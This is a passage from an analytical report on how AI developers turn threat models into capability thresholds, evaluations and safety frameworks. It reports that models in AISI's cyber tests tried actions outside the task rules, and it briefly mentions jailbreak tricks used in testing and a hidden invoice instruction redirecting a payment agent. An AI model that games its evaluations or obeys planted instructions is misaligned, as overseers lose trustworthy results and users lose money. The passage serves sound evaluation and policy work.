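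Most capability thresholds for biology contain no number. The Frontier Model Forum found that companies describe the help that would concern them as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and acknowledged that developers have to judge for themselves what these words mean. Two reviewers could agree that a model gives no significant help even if one would count a 10 per cent increase in successful attacks as significant and the other only a tenfold increase. Stating numbers would reveal their disagreement, which is Murray and colleagues' main argument for publishing estimates, even poor ones. They add that a company that never estimates the risk can't tell how much its safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient.

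Schuett and colleagues are right to object to letting estimates of catastrophic risk decide whether a model is released. When reasonable estimates differ a hundredfold, a developer under pressure can pick one that falls below the limit. But this objection doesn't justify keeping the estimates private, because a capability threshold also rests on assumptions about how many people will attack and how often they will succeed. A developer that publishes a threshold should also publish those assumptions, as ranges, and say which of them would change the decision if they were wrong.

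An estimate above the limit deserves more weight than one below it, because risk models tend to give a lower bound. If the risk from the routes analysts have included already exceeds the limit, the developer has good reason to stop.

A numerical limit suits fraud better. Banks and companies can count much of the loss, and fraud happens often enough to reveal a bad forecast within a year or two. A developer that sets the limit too high can then lower it before the damage becomes irreversible.

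## Turning a threat model into an evaluation

A limit on harm might allow a model to add at most $1 million a year to losses from invoice fraud. To apply that limit, a developer needs a test that it can run before release and that provides evidence about those losses.

### From the pathway to the test

The pathway shows where to test, which for the invoice fraud is the approval stage. If the other stages stay the same, raising the chance of approval from 10 to 15 per cent raises yearly losses from $2 million to the permitted $3 million.

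The evaluator then needs a task that can stand in for the stage. Defrauding real companies would be a crime, but the evaluator could set up a mock finance office where hired bookkeepers process invoices under a written payment policy. Two groups of volunteers try to get fake invoices paid, one with the model and one with only a search engine. Bookkeepers who know they are in an experiment may be unusually suspicious, and volunteers have less at stake than criminals. The evaluator should record such differences and say whether each makes the test easier or harder than the crime.

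The volunteers also need the same resources as the assumed attackers. Zhang links each attribute in his taxonomy of attackers to a choice about how to design the test. The last column of the table below applies his suggestions to the three fraudsters, with invented details.

| What the attacker has | What the evaluator sets | For the invoice fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | How hard testers work to draw out the model's abilities, from plain prompts to retraining | Plain prompts and published tricks for getting round refusals |
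| Knowledge | Who takes part, and which steps they get ready-made | People who have never worked in accounts |
| Organisation | Team size, and whether the team divides the work over several sessions | Teams of three |
| Equipment | Software, laboratory or network access | Laptops and rented email addresses |
| Money | Number of attempts and computing budget | $5,000 |
| Time | Length of the test, with extra time to learn the set-up | Two weeks |

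When the attacker already knows how to do part of the job, it is useful for the evaluation to provide those steps ready-made. If participants or the model have to start from scratch, they may fail at a step the real attacker would find easy, and the evaluator won't learn whether the model helps with the hard part.

Before the test starts, the evaluator should write down which result would change the decision. Here the developer could agree to hold the model back if it raises the approval rate above 15 per cent. But with 50 fake invoices in each group, a rise from 10 to 15 per cent would mean seven or eight payments instead of five, and chance could produce or hide that difference. The evaluator would need roughly 680 invoices per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise at the usual level of statistical significance. The evaluator should therefore also write down what happens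 if the result is inconclusive.

Fixed decision points don't help if the test can't show whether a model has crossed them. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses "yellow lines", tied to specific threat scenarios, and "red lines", tied to unacceptable outcomes. A model past a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and one past a red line should not go ahead. None of the 18 models assessed crossed a red line. For biology and chemistry, however, the laboratory could not rule out that most of them had crossed the yellow line, and concluded that it would need more detailed threat modelling to say more.

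### How many attempts the attacker gets

Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 3 per cent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1 - 0.03)^n$$

The model's chance of succeeding at least once is 14 per cent in five attempts and 95 per cent in a hundred. A developer that gives it five attempts will therefore usually report that it can't do the task, and one that gives it a hundred will usually report that it can.

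The right number depends on what the attacker can afford. The security company Irregular has proposed measuring the cost per success, which AISI (the UK government's AI Security Institute) explains as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At a 3% success rate, if each attempt costs $10, a success costs about $333 on average, which almost any criminal can afford. If each attempt costs $10,000, a success costs about $333,000, which is too expensive for hobbyists, so the threat model no longer includes them.

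The formula can also overstate the danger. A model might average 3 per cent on a set of 100 tasks because it always solves three and never solves the other 97, in which case more attempts wouldn't help. Evaluators need results for each task to detect this. The attacker also has to recognise which attempt worked. A hacker finds out at once whether a program breaks into a system, but somebody following a faulty laboratory protocol may spend weeks on it before noticing the fault.

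Failed attempts can also alert the defender. Suppose each attempt has a 3 per cent chance of success, and the defender notices one failed attempt in ten and then shuts the attacker out for good. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then at most 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.1), or about 24 per cent, however many attempts the attacker can pay for.

An attacker can also spend the money on one long attempt, which gives the model time to explore and correct its mistakes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the length of attempts in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Models solved about 8 per cent of the institute's narrow hacking tasks only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens. One recent model could reliably do tasks that take a skilled person around 40 minutes when it had 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks that take around four hours when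 it had 50 million.

AISI therefore recommends reporting a curve of results at different computing budgets. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Extra computing helped most on tasks where a model could check its own work, such as hacking. On a set of health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget, so a small budget is less likely to understate a model's abilities when the threat is bad advice than when it is a cyberattack.

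### Who stands in for the attacker

Automated tests, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials each put somebody different in the attacker's place.

No person plays the attacker in an automated test. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, consists of 322 questions that virologists with PhDs wrote about laboratory problems. A high score shows that the model can help someone who knows what to ask and can recognise a good answer. Other automated tests give an AI agent a whole task, which assumes an attacker who delegates the work. Such an attacker needs money for computing and a rough idea of the goal, but little skill.

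In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and try to get dangerous help from the model. This suits a threat model with a trained attacker better than one with a beginner, who could be fooled by wrong answers that a specialist would spot. The results also depend on which specialists take part. According to Zhang, those who tested Claude Opus 4.6 for Anthropic tended to think it multiplied research effort but could not produce truly novel ideas, and a different panel might have disagreed.

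An uplift trial compares people who have the model with similar people who don't, so it measures the model's contribution directly. The results apply to real attackers only if the recruits resemble them in skill and persistence. Trials also take a long time, and attackers may have changed how they use AI by the time the results come out.

In an earlier trial, RAND gave novices and more technical users eight hours and the leading chatbots of August 2025 to solve a set of hacking exercises. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder exercises. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) then tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on the same exercises. The agent solved each of them in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge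 of hacking. The first trial assumed that a novice would ask for advice and then do the work, but by April 2026 a novice could have the agent do it.

### Two trials with novices

Two biology trials published in early 2026 seem to contradict each other. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put novices in a physical laboratory and found no significant benefit from AI. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on questions and computer-based tasks and found a large one. (The Zhang who led the second study, a collaboration between Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, did not write the taxonomy of attackers.)

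| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices: 10 from outside science and engineering, 47 with a technical background |
| Work | Laboratory tasks that model making a virus from a known genetic sequence | Eight sets of biology questions and computer-based tasks |
| Time | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
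| Result without AI | 6.6% completed the core sequence | About 5% accuracy |
| Result with AI | 5.2% completed the core sequence | Over 17% accuracy |
| Estimated effect | 1.4 times the success rate on a typical task (range 0.74 to 2.62) | 4.16 times (range 2.63 to 6.87) |

The two estimates in the last row are on different scales. Zhang and colleagues describe their novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but the range they give is for an odds ratio. A rise in accuracy from 5 to 17 per cent is a factor of about 3.4, which is still far more than 1.4.

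The laboratory trial had too few successes to rule out an effect of AI. The core sequence was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type common in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it, as did five of the 76 without. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. Even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. The researchers therefore pooled the results from all the tasks after the fact, which produced the estimate of 1.4.

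Other results from the trial also suggest a modest benefit. In the group with AI, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. A larger share of that group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

A likely explanation for the gap between the trials is that a novice can copy a model's answer into a written test but has to do laboratory work by hand. Differences between the models can't explain much of the gap, because participants in both trials used models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In the written test, Zhang and colleagues found signs that many responses contained text from the models, and the models often scored higher alone than the novices who used them. In the laboratory, participants with and without AI both named YouTube as the most helpful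 resource. When they had to choose DNA fragments and chemicals, the models frequently gave wrong answers, and participants with AI asked for the right materials no more often than those without it.

The length of the work may also matter. Over eight weeks, people with a search engine can find much of what a model would have told them on the first day. One result in the written study is consistent with this. On a long virology task, the researchers gave everyone the scientific paper describing the method, and the groups scored about the same (58 per cent without AI and 53 per cent with it). This result is weaker than the others because the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions.

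The written study suggests that lack of specialist knowledge has become a weaker barrier for novices. Novices scored 28 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without it on the Virology Capabilities Test, while experts with a search engine and 15 to 30 minutes per question scored 22 per cent. The laboratory trial suggests that practical work still stopped most novices who worked alone in mid-2025. A novice who wants to make a weapon has to get past both barriers. Neither study provides much evidence about trained microbiologists, who have already passed them.

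The laboratory trial also tested assumptions about which steps in the pathway are difficult. Specialists had expected growing cells to be difficult because it requires sterile technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells, which people usually learn from a mentor. But more than half of the participants without AI succeeded, and the later tasks were much harder than expected. An evaluator who had relied on the specialists to identify the bottleneck might have tested the wrong stage.

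Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The trial was easier than a real project in some ways, since participants had an equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. It was harder in others, since they couldn't ask another person for help or study between sessions, and 40 per cent of those with AI never showed a model a picture of their work.

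### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers a whole attack instead of one stage. AISI built a "cyber range", a simulated company network, in which an AI agent has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps form nine milestones, and the agent has a standard set of hacking tools.

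Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. No model has completed the attack with a limit below 30 million, so evaluators who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that AI could not do it.

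Three successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. If the rate is 30 per cent, an attacker who can make five attempts has an 83 per cent chance of at least one success.

The test conditions represent a threat in which the attacker already has access to a small, weakly defended network and directs the model to attack it. Nobody is actively defending the network, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it can't be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) gives a reason for caution about assuming that it could. It reports that, in a separate set of simulated networks, AI systems got past some defences but left warning signals, and that their results varied a lot from one run to the next.

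Mythos Preview failed on a second range, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network that it had to cross first, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A newer version of Mythos completed that range in three of ten attempts, according to the news site The Decoder.

Evaluators also need to check successes, because a model that reaches the goal through a flaw in the test environment hasn't shown that it could break into a real company. When AISI looked for cheating in its cyber tests, every model it examined had tried something outside the rules of the task.

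### Who might adapt an open-weight model

The evaluator of an open-weight model also has to decide how far an attacker could improve it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) assumes that malicious users might retrain the models to make them more dangerous. Before the release in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained private versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

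Even these versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" threshold in both areas. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached that threshold either. Another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

The study assumes an attacker with the skills and training software of a leading AI company. Zhang puts large-scale retraining of this kind in his $1 million to $10 million band, beyond the means of most criminals. Testing against such a capable attacker makes the result more reassuring than a test with ordinary prompts would have been. But the assumption is less extreme than it looks, because one capable group could retrain the model and share it with people who lack those skills.

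The result also depends on the methods used in 2025, while the model's parameters will remain available as training methods and tools improve. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether retraining could bring the model to the High threshold. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or judge whether OpenAI should release it.

### What a passed test can rule out

Some critics argue that standard benchmarks don't correspond to any real threat, partly because developers often don't specify the attacker, as Zhang complains. Hong and colleagues object that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, yet people treat the scores as a guide to what novices could do. Sperisen and colleagues argue that the main thing missing from hacking exercises is a defender, who may also have AI.

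Benchmarks are still useful for comparing models, because anyone can easily repeat them on each new release. An unrealistic test can even support a claim of safety if it is easier than the real attack. If a model can't break into an undefended network, even with a large budget and skilled testers, it is unlikely to break into a defended one.

This defence of benchmarks stops working once models start to succeed on them. A high score on an easy test neither rules out the threat nor shows that the real attack would work. The evaluator then needs a harder, more realistic test, which costs more and takes longer.

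Anthropic reached this point with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Zhang recounts that the company tested the model extensively but could not confidently rule out that it could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic warned that ruling out the next capability threshold might soon be difficult or impossible with current methods. A realistic test of the weapons threat would need a team of specialists working for months on something close to a weapons project, and hardly anyone could run such a test safely or legally.

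Running an existing test more times would solve only part of the problem. If a model fails a task ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. It would have to fail about 100 times in a row before an evaluator could be reasonably confident that the rate was below 3 per cent. Even then, the result would apply only to that task, those tools and that prompting method. For example, even a thousand failed runs by a chatbot would not have shown RAND that an agent would solve its exercises a few months later.

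David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told a Canadian parliamentary committee in the same month that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but cannot show it is safe. His claim is too strong for weak models, which fail even easy tests when given generous help. He is largely right about the most capable models, whose developers have to decide on safeguards without knowing whether the models are dangerous.

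## How company safety frameworks use threat models to set thresholds

Developers can seldom prove that a highly capable model is safe, so it matters a lot where their frameworks set the thresholds. Most thresholds contain a threat model, and changing a few words in it can change which models need stronger safeguards.

### Four kinds of threshold

A compute threshold is an amount of calculation used to train a model. It is based only on the assumption that bigger training runs tend to produce more dangerous models, and it does not specify an actor, route or harm. Developers can use it to decide when to test a model. In October 2024, Anthropic decided to run its full assessment whenever a model's "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, or after six months of other improvements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records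 the change.

A capability threshold describes something a model can do, often for a particular kind of person. For example, "Significant help to people with undergraduate science degrees who want to make a known weapon" specifies an actor, part of the path to harm, and an outcome. Evaluators can test whether a model gives this help before it is released. The threshold is useful only if giving those people that kind of help is what would lead to the harm.

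A risk threshold limits how likely a given amount of harm may be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, in which the non-profit SaferAI graded twelve companies' frameworks, gives the example of keeping the chance of more than $500 million in damage a year below 1 per cent. To apply that limit, a developer needs a full risk model, including an estimate of how many people will attempt an attack. None of the twelve companies states its tolerance for risk this way.

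An outcome threshold starts from an event the developer wants to prevent and depends on how much a model would contribute to it. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2* uses outcome thresholds. Meta argues that the outcomes people want to prevent change more slowly than AI capabilities, so the thresholds should last longer. But Meta then has to judge how much one model contributes to an event that has many other causes.

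SaferAI recommends that developers pair a measure of danger, such as a benchmark score, with a measure of control, such as a success rate below 1 per cent for attempts to get round the safeguards. A developer would choose the pair so that the residual risk stays below its stated tolerance. None of the companies had published a measurable target of that kind for its safeguards against misuse.

### What the main frameworks guard against

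The table compares four companies' thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI's thresholds are from April 2025, and Google DeepMind's are from version 3.0 of its framework, published in September 2025.

| Company | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making known weapons; replacing a scarce specialist for a well-resourced team making new ones | No threshold |
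| OpenAI | "High": meaningful help to novices in making known threats. "Critical": help to experts in making a highly dangerous new one | "High": removing obstacles to large-scale attacks. "Critical": finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or running a new kind of attack from a general instruction |
| Google DeepMind | Uplift to low- and medium-resourced actors, measured in reference scenarios | One level, also defined by uplift in reference scenarios |
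| Meta | Known medium-impact weapons for less skilled actors; high-impact weapons for skilled ones; new biological weapons for skilled ones | Cheaper attacks on organisations with typical defences; automated use of unknown software flaws; fraud on a very large scale |

These differences would affect decisions about, for example, a model that can find serious flaws in popular software far more cheaply than a team of experts. The model could reach High or Critical under OpenAI's framework. Meta's framework has a scenario for flaws that would take an expert team a month or more to find. Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the company would have to deal with the model under its other policies.

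The frameworks also differ on fraud. OpenAI's severity test would probably exclude the invoice fraud, but Meta lists large-scale fraud and scams among its catastrophic outcomes. In Meta's scenario, AI automates most of the operation: choosing victims, winning their trust, running tens of thousands of fake accounts and laundering the money. A model that only wrote better messages for the three invoice fraudsters would do far less than this scenario describes.

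Neither of Anthropic's two weapons thresholds covers a well-resourced team that wants to produce a known, high-impact agent, although Meta has a scenario for that group. A model that helps beginners make a known weapon will probably help experts too, so a model that helps such a team may already have crossed the lower threshold. But the safeguards at that level are meant to stop individuals and small teams, and an expert group might get past them.

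Shanghai AI Lab developed its framework of yellow and red lines with Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety. For each risk, analysts describe the environment in which people use the model, the source of the threat, and the capability that enables the harm. A company that lets an AI agent pay invoices unsupervised is a different environment from one where the same agent only drafts emails. A hidden instruction in an invoice can cause a payment only in the first company, but a capability threshold alone would not distinguish the two cases because the agent's capabilities are the same in both.

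### Three wordings of one Anthropic threshold

Anthropic has rewritten its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons twice in little more than a year. The original, in version 2.1 of its policy (March 2025), covered CBRN weapons in general and applied to capabilities that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs", according to the version log on its website (Anthropic, 2026). By April 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) referred to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Version 3.3 introduced the current wording in May, and version 3.4 keeps it.

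| Version | Actor | Lets in | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Moderately resourced state programmes | Substantial help with any CBRN weapon, known or new | Private groups with the same money and staff |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Private groups, such as a rich cult that recruits scientists | Teams without experts |
| 3.3 and 3.4 (from May 2026) | Well-resourced teams that would otherwise need a world-leading specialist | Any such team, with or without a state behind it | Help that falls short of replacing the specialist; known agents |

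The 2025 threshold referred to "state programmes", so on a literal reading it excluded a model that helped a private group like Aum Shinrikyo, even though that cult spent more on its sarin programme than some states might. The change to "teams" corrected this.

The latest version replaces "uplift" with substitution, meaning the model must be able to stand in for the specialist. A team using the model must be able to do everything from designing an agent to spreading it.

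A hypothetical case shows how much this narrows the threshold. Suppose a well-funded team has a 2 per cent chance of success without a leading specialist and a 20 per cent chance with one. A model that raises the team's chance from 2 to 10 per cent makes success five times as likely, but it doesn't replace the specialist. A second team already employs such a specialist, and the same model raises its chance from 20 to 30 per cent. If both teams were state programmes, an evaluator could reasonably have called both gains substantial uplift under the 2025 wording. Under the present wording, the model has probably not crossed the threshold for either team.

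Anthropic also added footnotes that make the threshold easier to apply. They describe the team, which has millions of dollars and includes recent PhDs, and they set a minimum severity. The weapon must be able to cause consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19, so an agent that could kill at most 50,000 people would not meet the threshold.

The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so a rival's release can't raise it. Anthropic can still compare itself with rivals when it decides whether to go ahead. If that comparison is a major factor in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, must approve the risk report.

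The wording also assumes that expertise is the main barrier. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices struggled with practical work even with advice from a model. If a team with recent PhDs has the same trouble, it might still fail with a model that could supply all of the specialist's knowledge. An evaluator who tested only for that knowledge would then place the model above the threshold too early. If the main barrier is instead the time and labour of ordinary scientists, a model could remove it without replacing a famous specialist, and the evaluator would place the model above the threshold too late.

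### From "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute"

In version 1.1 of its safety framework, published in February 2025, Meta reserved the Critical level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. The High level covered a model that gave significant uplift but didn't enable any scenario.

Suppose two companies each have a model that can run the whole fraud operation in Meta's scenario. Neither model is Critical, because neither uniquely enables the operation, and on a literal reading neither is High, because that rating excludes models that enable it at all. Meta's reviewers would probably have chosen High anyway, but nobody outside the company could have shown that the text required it.

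The 2025 framework justified the test by saying that if a model did not uniquely enable an essential part of the pathway, that part was "still a barrier". This is false if a rival's model has already removed the barrier, and the wording would then have hidden a serious danger.

In version 2 of Meta's framework, a model reaches High if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to any of the threat scenarios. This now includes models that provide only part of the help, or help that is also available elsewhere. Meta also now judges whether an outcome is new by comparing it with what people could do without general-purpose AI, so competitors' releases no longer raise the baseline. Version 2 keeps "uniquely enable" in one of two routes to Critical, which covers deployments whose risk Meta cannot mitigate. The other route covers models whose continued development could substantially contribute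 to a scenario.

The scenarios changed too. In 2025, the first cyber scenario required an attack on a fully patched network with state-of-the-art protection. The new one requires only that the target have defences typical of its kind of organisation, so a hospital running old software would count. But the attack must now cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, which the earlier description of the outcome didn't specify.

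The newer version of Meta's framework uses milder wording for its responses. At Critical, "stop development" has become "develop with mitigations", and at High, "do not release" has become "deploy with mitigations". The new labels partly describe what Meta could already do, since both versions let it proceed after bringing the risk down to a moderate level. But Meta used to limit access to a Critical model to a small number of experts, and now promises "heightened access controls", which is less specific.

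"Substantially" is as vague as "significant" was. In 2025, Meta said the science of evaluation was not robust enough for definitive numbers, and left the final assessment of uplift to senior staff. Under version 2, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk assign the level. The new wording covers more models, but outsiders still can't predict what those two will count as substantial.

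### Two decisions in September 2026

OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity in September 2026. OpenAI's definition of that level does not mention an attacker. If a model can plan and carry out an attack on a well-defended target from a general instruction, the attacker's skill hardly matters, and the threat model includes almost anyone who can use the model freely. Profiles of the kind Zhang proposes would then distinguish attackers more by motive and access than by ability, which is a reason for the profiles to record motive.

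The decision also showed a weakness in the framework. OpenAI had committed to halting development at Critical until it specified adequate safeguards, but the version that SaferAI graded described security measures in detail only for models at High. SaferAI gave OpenAI 10 per cent for explaining how secure a model at each level must be. From the framework and the rating alone, an outsider could tell that the measures for High might not be enough, but not which measures would be.

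In the same month, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had passed its threshold for known biological and chemical weapons, but not the higher threshold for new ones. If the model passed the higher threshold, Anthropic would extend its protections to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying pathways, and share them with policymakers.

In February, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes. Seven months later, it placed a newer model below its higher threshold. Anthropic had changed the threshold in between, so the two judgements do not show that the newer model was less dangerous.

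The specialists who tested Opus 4.6 tended to think it multiplied research effort without producing truly novel ideas. The multiplied effort is evidence of substantial uplift, which counts towards crossing the 2025 threshold. The lack of novel ideas counts against crossing the present threshold, because a model without them is a poor replacement for a leading specialist. The same test results could therefore have supported different decisions in February and September.

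### How SaferAI graded the frameworks

SaferAI's researchers turned standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Two researchers scored each company from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency. SaferAI published the reasons for all 780 scores.

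Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. The table below gives the risk modelling scores and three of the criteria behind them.

| Company | Risk modelling | Uses and publishes risk models | Defines its method | Outside validation |
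|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 41% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| xAI | 31% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Anthropic | 29% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 18% | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| G42 | 15% | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 13% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Amazon | 11% | 10% | 0% | 25% |
| Cohere | 9% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 5% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Magic | 4% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 4% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

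No company published how likely or how severe it thought its scenarios were. No company scored above 10 per cent for using surprises from red-teaming to update its risk models, and nine of the twelve scored zero on looking for kinds of risk they had not already listed. Ten scored 10 per cent or less on tracking changes outside the company, such as attackers becoming more skilled. Such changes can make a threshold out of date even if the AI model stays the same. In RAND's hacking exercises, a lack of certain skills stopped novices who were using chatbots. When RAND repeated the exercises months later with an AI agent, novices no longer needed those skills.

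The grades measure what companies published, so a company with careful but private risk models would score badly, and a company could score well with a clear threshold that was far too high. xAI scored zero for its risk modelling method but still came second in that category, because it had published five concrete steps by which someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon. SaferAI considers this the best example in any of the frameworks. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third overall.

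Some of the grades are now out of date, because SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, and the version of Meta's framework that still contained the phrase "uniquely enable". SaferAI's benchmark is deliberately ambitious, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Companies will find it harder to dismiss the comparison with their peers, because every practice behind the 54 per cent was already in some company's framework.

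### Whether companies should publish the pathways

To get full marks from SaferAI on publication, a company would have to publish a risk model for every area it covers, with dangerous details removed. SaferAI also wants to see the method, the experts involved and the scenarios the company decided not to prioritise. Meta withholds the individual steps of its scenarios, saying it is still working out how to balance transparency and security. It gave almost the same reason in February 2025.

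How much an attacker could learn from a published threat model depends on its level of detail. No criminal would learn anything from the four stages of the invoice fraud. OpenAI has already named the stages of a biological attack, from ideation to release, and that list doesn't help anyone make a weapon. The danger begins when a company reveals which biological agents it worries about most, at which step most attempts fail, and how its model helped a tester get past that step. These details would show an attacker where to spend money and what to ask the model.

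The bottleneck is also what outsiders most need to check. A company that misjudged it, as the specialists did before the laboratory trial, could test the wrong step for years if no outsider could see the mistake. But nobody can withdraw a detailed pathway once it is public.

A company can publish much of its risk model without this danger. It can name the actor, the baseline, the size of the harm, the broad stages and its range for the overall probability. It can also say who reviewed the work and what they disagreed about. An outsider could then see, for instance, that two companies had set the same threshold while assuming very different numbers of attackers. For biological and chemical weapons, a company's own assurances about the remaining details are a poor substitute for letting independent specialists read those details in confidence.

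External reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports must have no financial interest in the company. They see each report with only legally necessary redactions, and publish their views on its reasoning and on whether the material removed from the public version matters. In the public version, Anthropic says where it has removed something and tries to give a brief reason.

But the review is required only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model past a different threshold, the one for automated AI research. A report on a model past the threshold for new biological weapons could leave out the bottleneck without any outside review, unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asked for one. Anthropic should require the review for these reports too, because redactions about biological risk are the easiest to justify and the hardest to check.

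### Whether the revisions are learning or loosening

Companies need to be able to revise a threat model because attackers change their methods, tests show that an expected barrier is easy to overcome, and some early wording proves impossible to apply. But commercial pressure could also lead a company to decide that its thresholds are mistaken just as its models approach them.

Google DeepMind's change from version 2.0 to 3.0 of its safety framework looks more like loosening. Version 2.0 had a threshold for AI that could substantially accelerate AI research, with doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Version 3.0 compares progress with "historical rates" and gives no figure. The company also merged two cyber thresholds that had numerical benchmarks into one that has none. SaferAI found no clear justification for these changes, though it notes that a company's internal practice may be stricter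 than its public text.

Anthropic has made its threshold for automated research more precise. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Anthropic defines doubling as two years' progress in one, so a measure of AI development that normally grows ninefold each year would have to grow 81-fold, not 18-fold. In July 2026, the company added that the threshold is not crossed if AI merely keeps progress steady while other sources of progress slow down, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway acceleration and a steady trend suggests there isn't one. The change means some models no longer cross the threshold, but Anthropic gave its reasoning, so readers can follow the argument and disagree with it.

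A threat model can also justify a narrower safeguard. In May 2025, Anthropic dropped its requirement that security for models past the lower weapons threshold protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger was many people using a model without safeguards, and that a widely shared method of bypassing the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft. Few employees could steal the model in any case. This comparison of probabilities is reasonable, but a single thief could put the model online for many people to use without safeguards.

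The footnotes on the team, the baseline and the severity make the rewritten threshold for new weapons easier to test, and including private groups corrected a mistake. But the threshold is also looser, because a model must be able to replace a specialist to reach it, which is harder than providing substantial uplift. The changelog contains one reason for the May revision, that it should "better track the threat model of concern", but no explanation of why large gains short of replacement had stopped being part of that concern.

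Anthropic has also changed what it commits to do at a threshold. Since version 3.0 of its framework, it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful company paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead with a model past the automated-research threshold. SaferAI cites Anthropic's long explanation of the change as an example of openness. The explanation lets people judge the decision, but the new commitment is still weaker than the one it replaced.

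A company could make future revisions easier to judge by applying the old and new wording to the same models. Anthropic, for example, could say whether Opus 5.5 would have crossed the 2025 threshold, and on what evidence. If both versions give the same result, the revision has mostly clarified the policy. If the model would have crossed only the old threshold, the company should explain why the help the model gives to a state programme is now acceptable.

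## How threat models shape usage rules and safeguards

Once a model has crossed a threshold, its developer has to decide what each user may do with it. A usage policy sets the rules, and safeguards enforce them. Both need a threat model, because a criminal and a security engineer may send the model the same request.

### From a threat model to a rule

Anthropic based its rules on hacking partly on misuse it had seen. In September 2025, it added a section on breaking into computers and networks to its usage policy, citing its March report on malicious uses of Claude.

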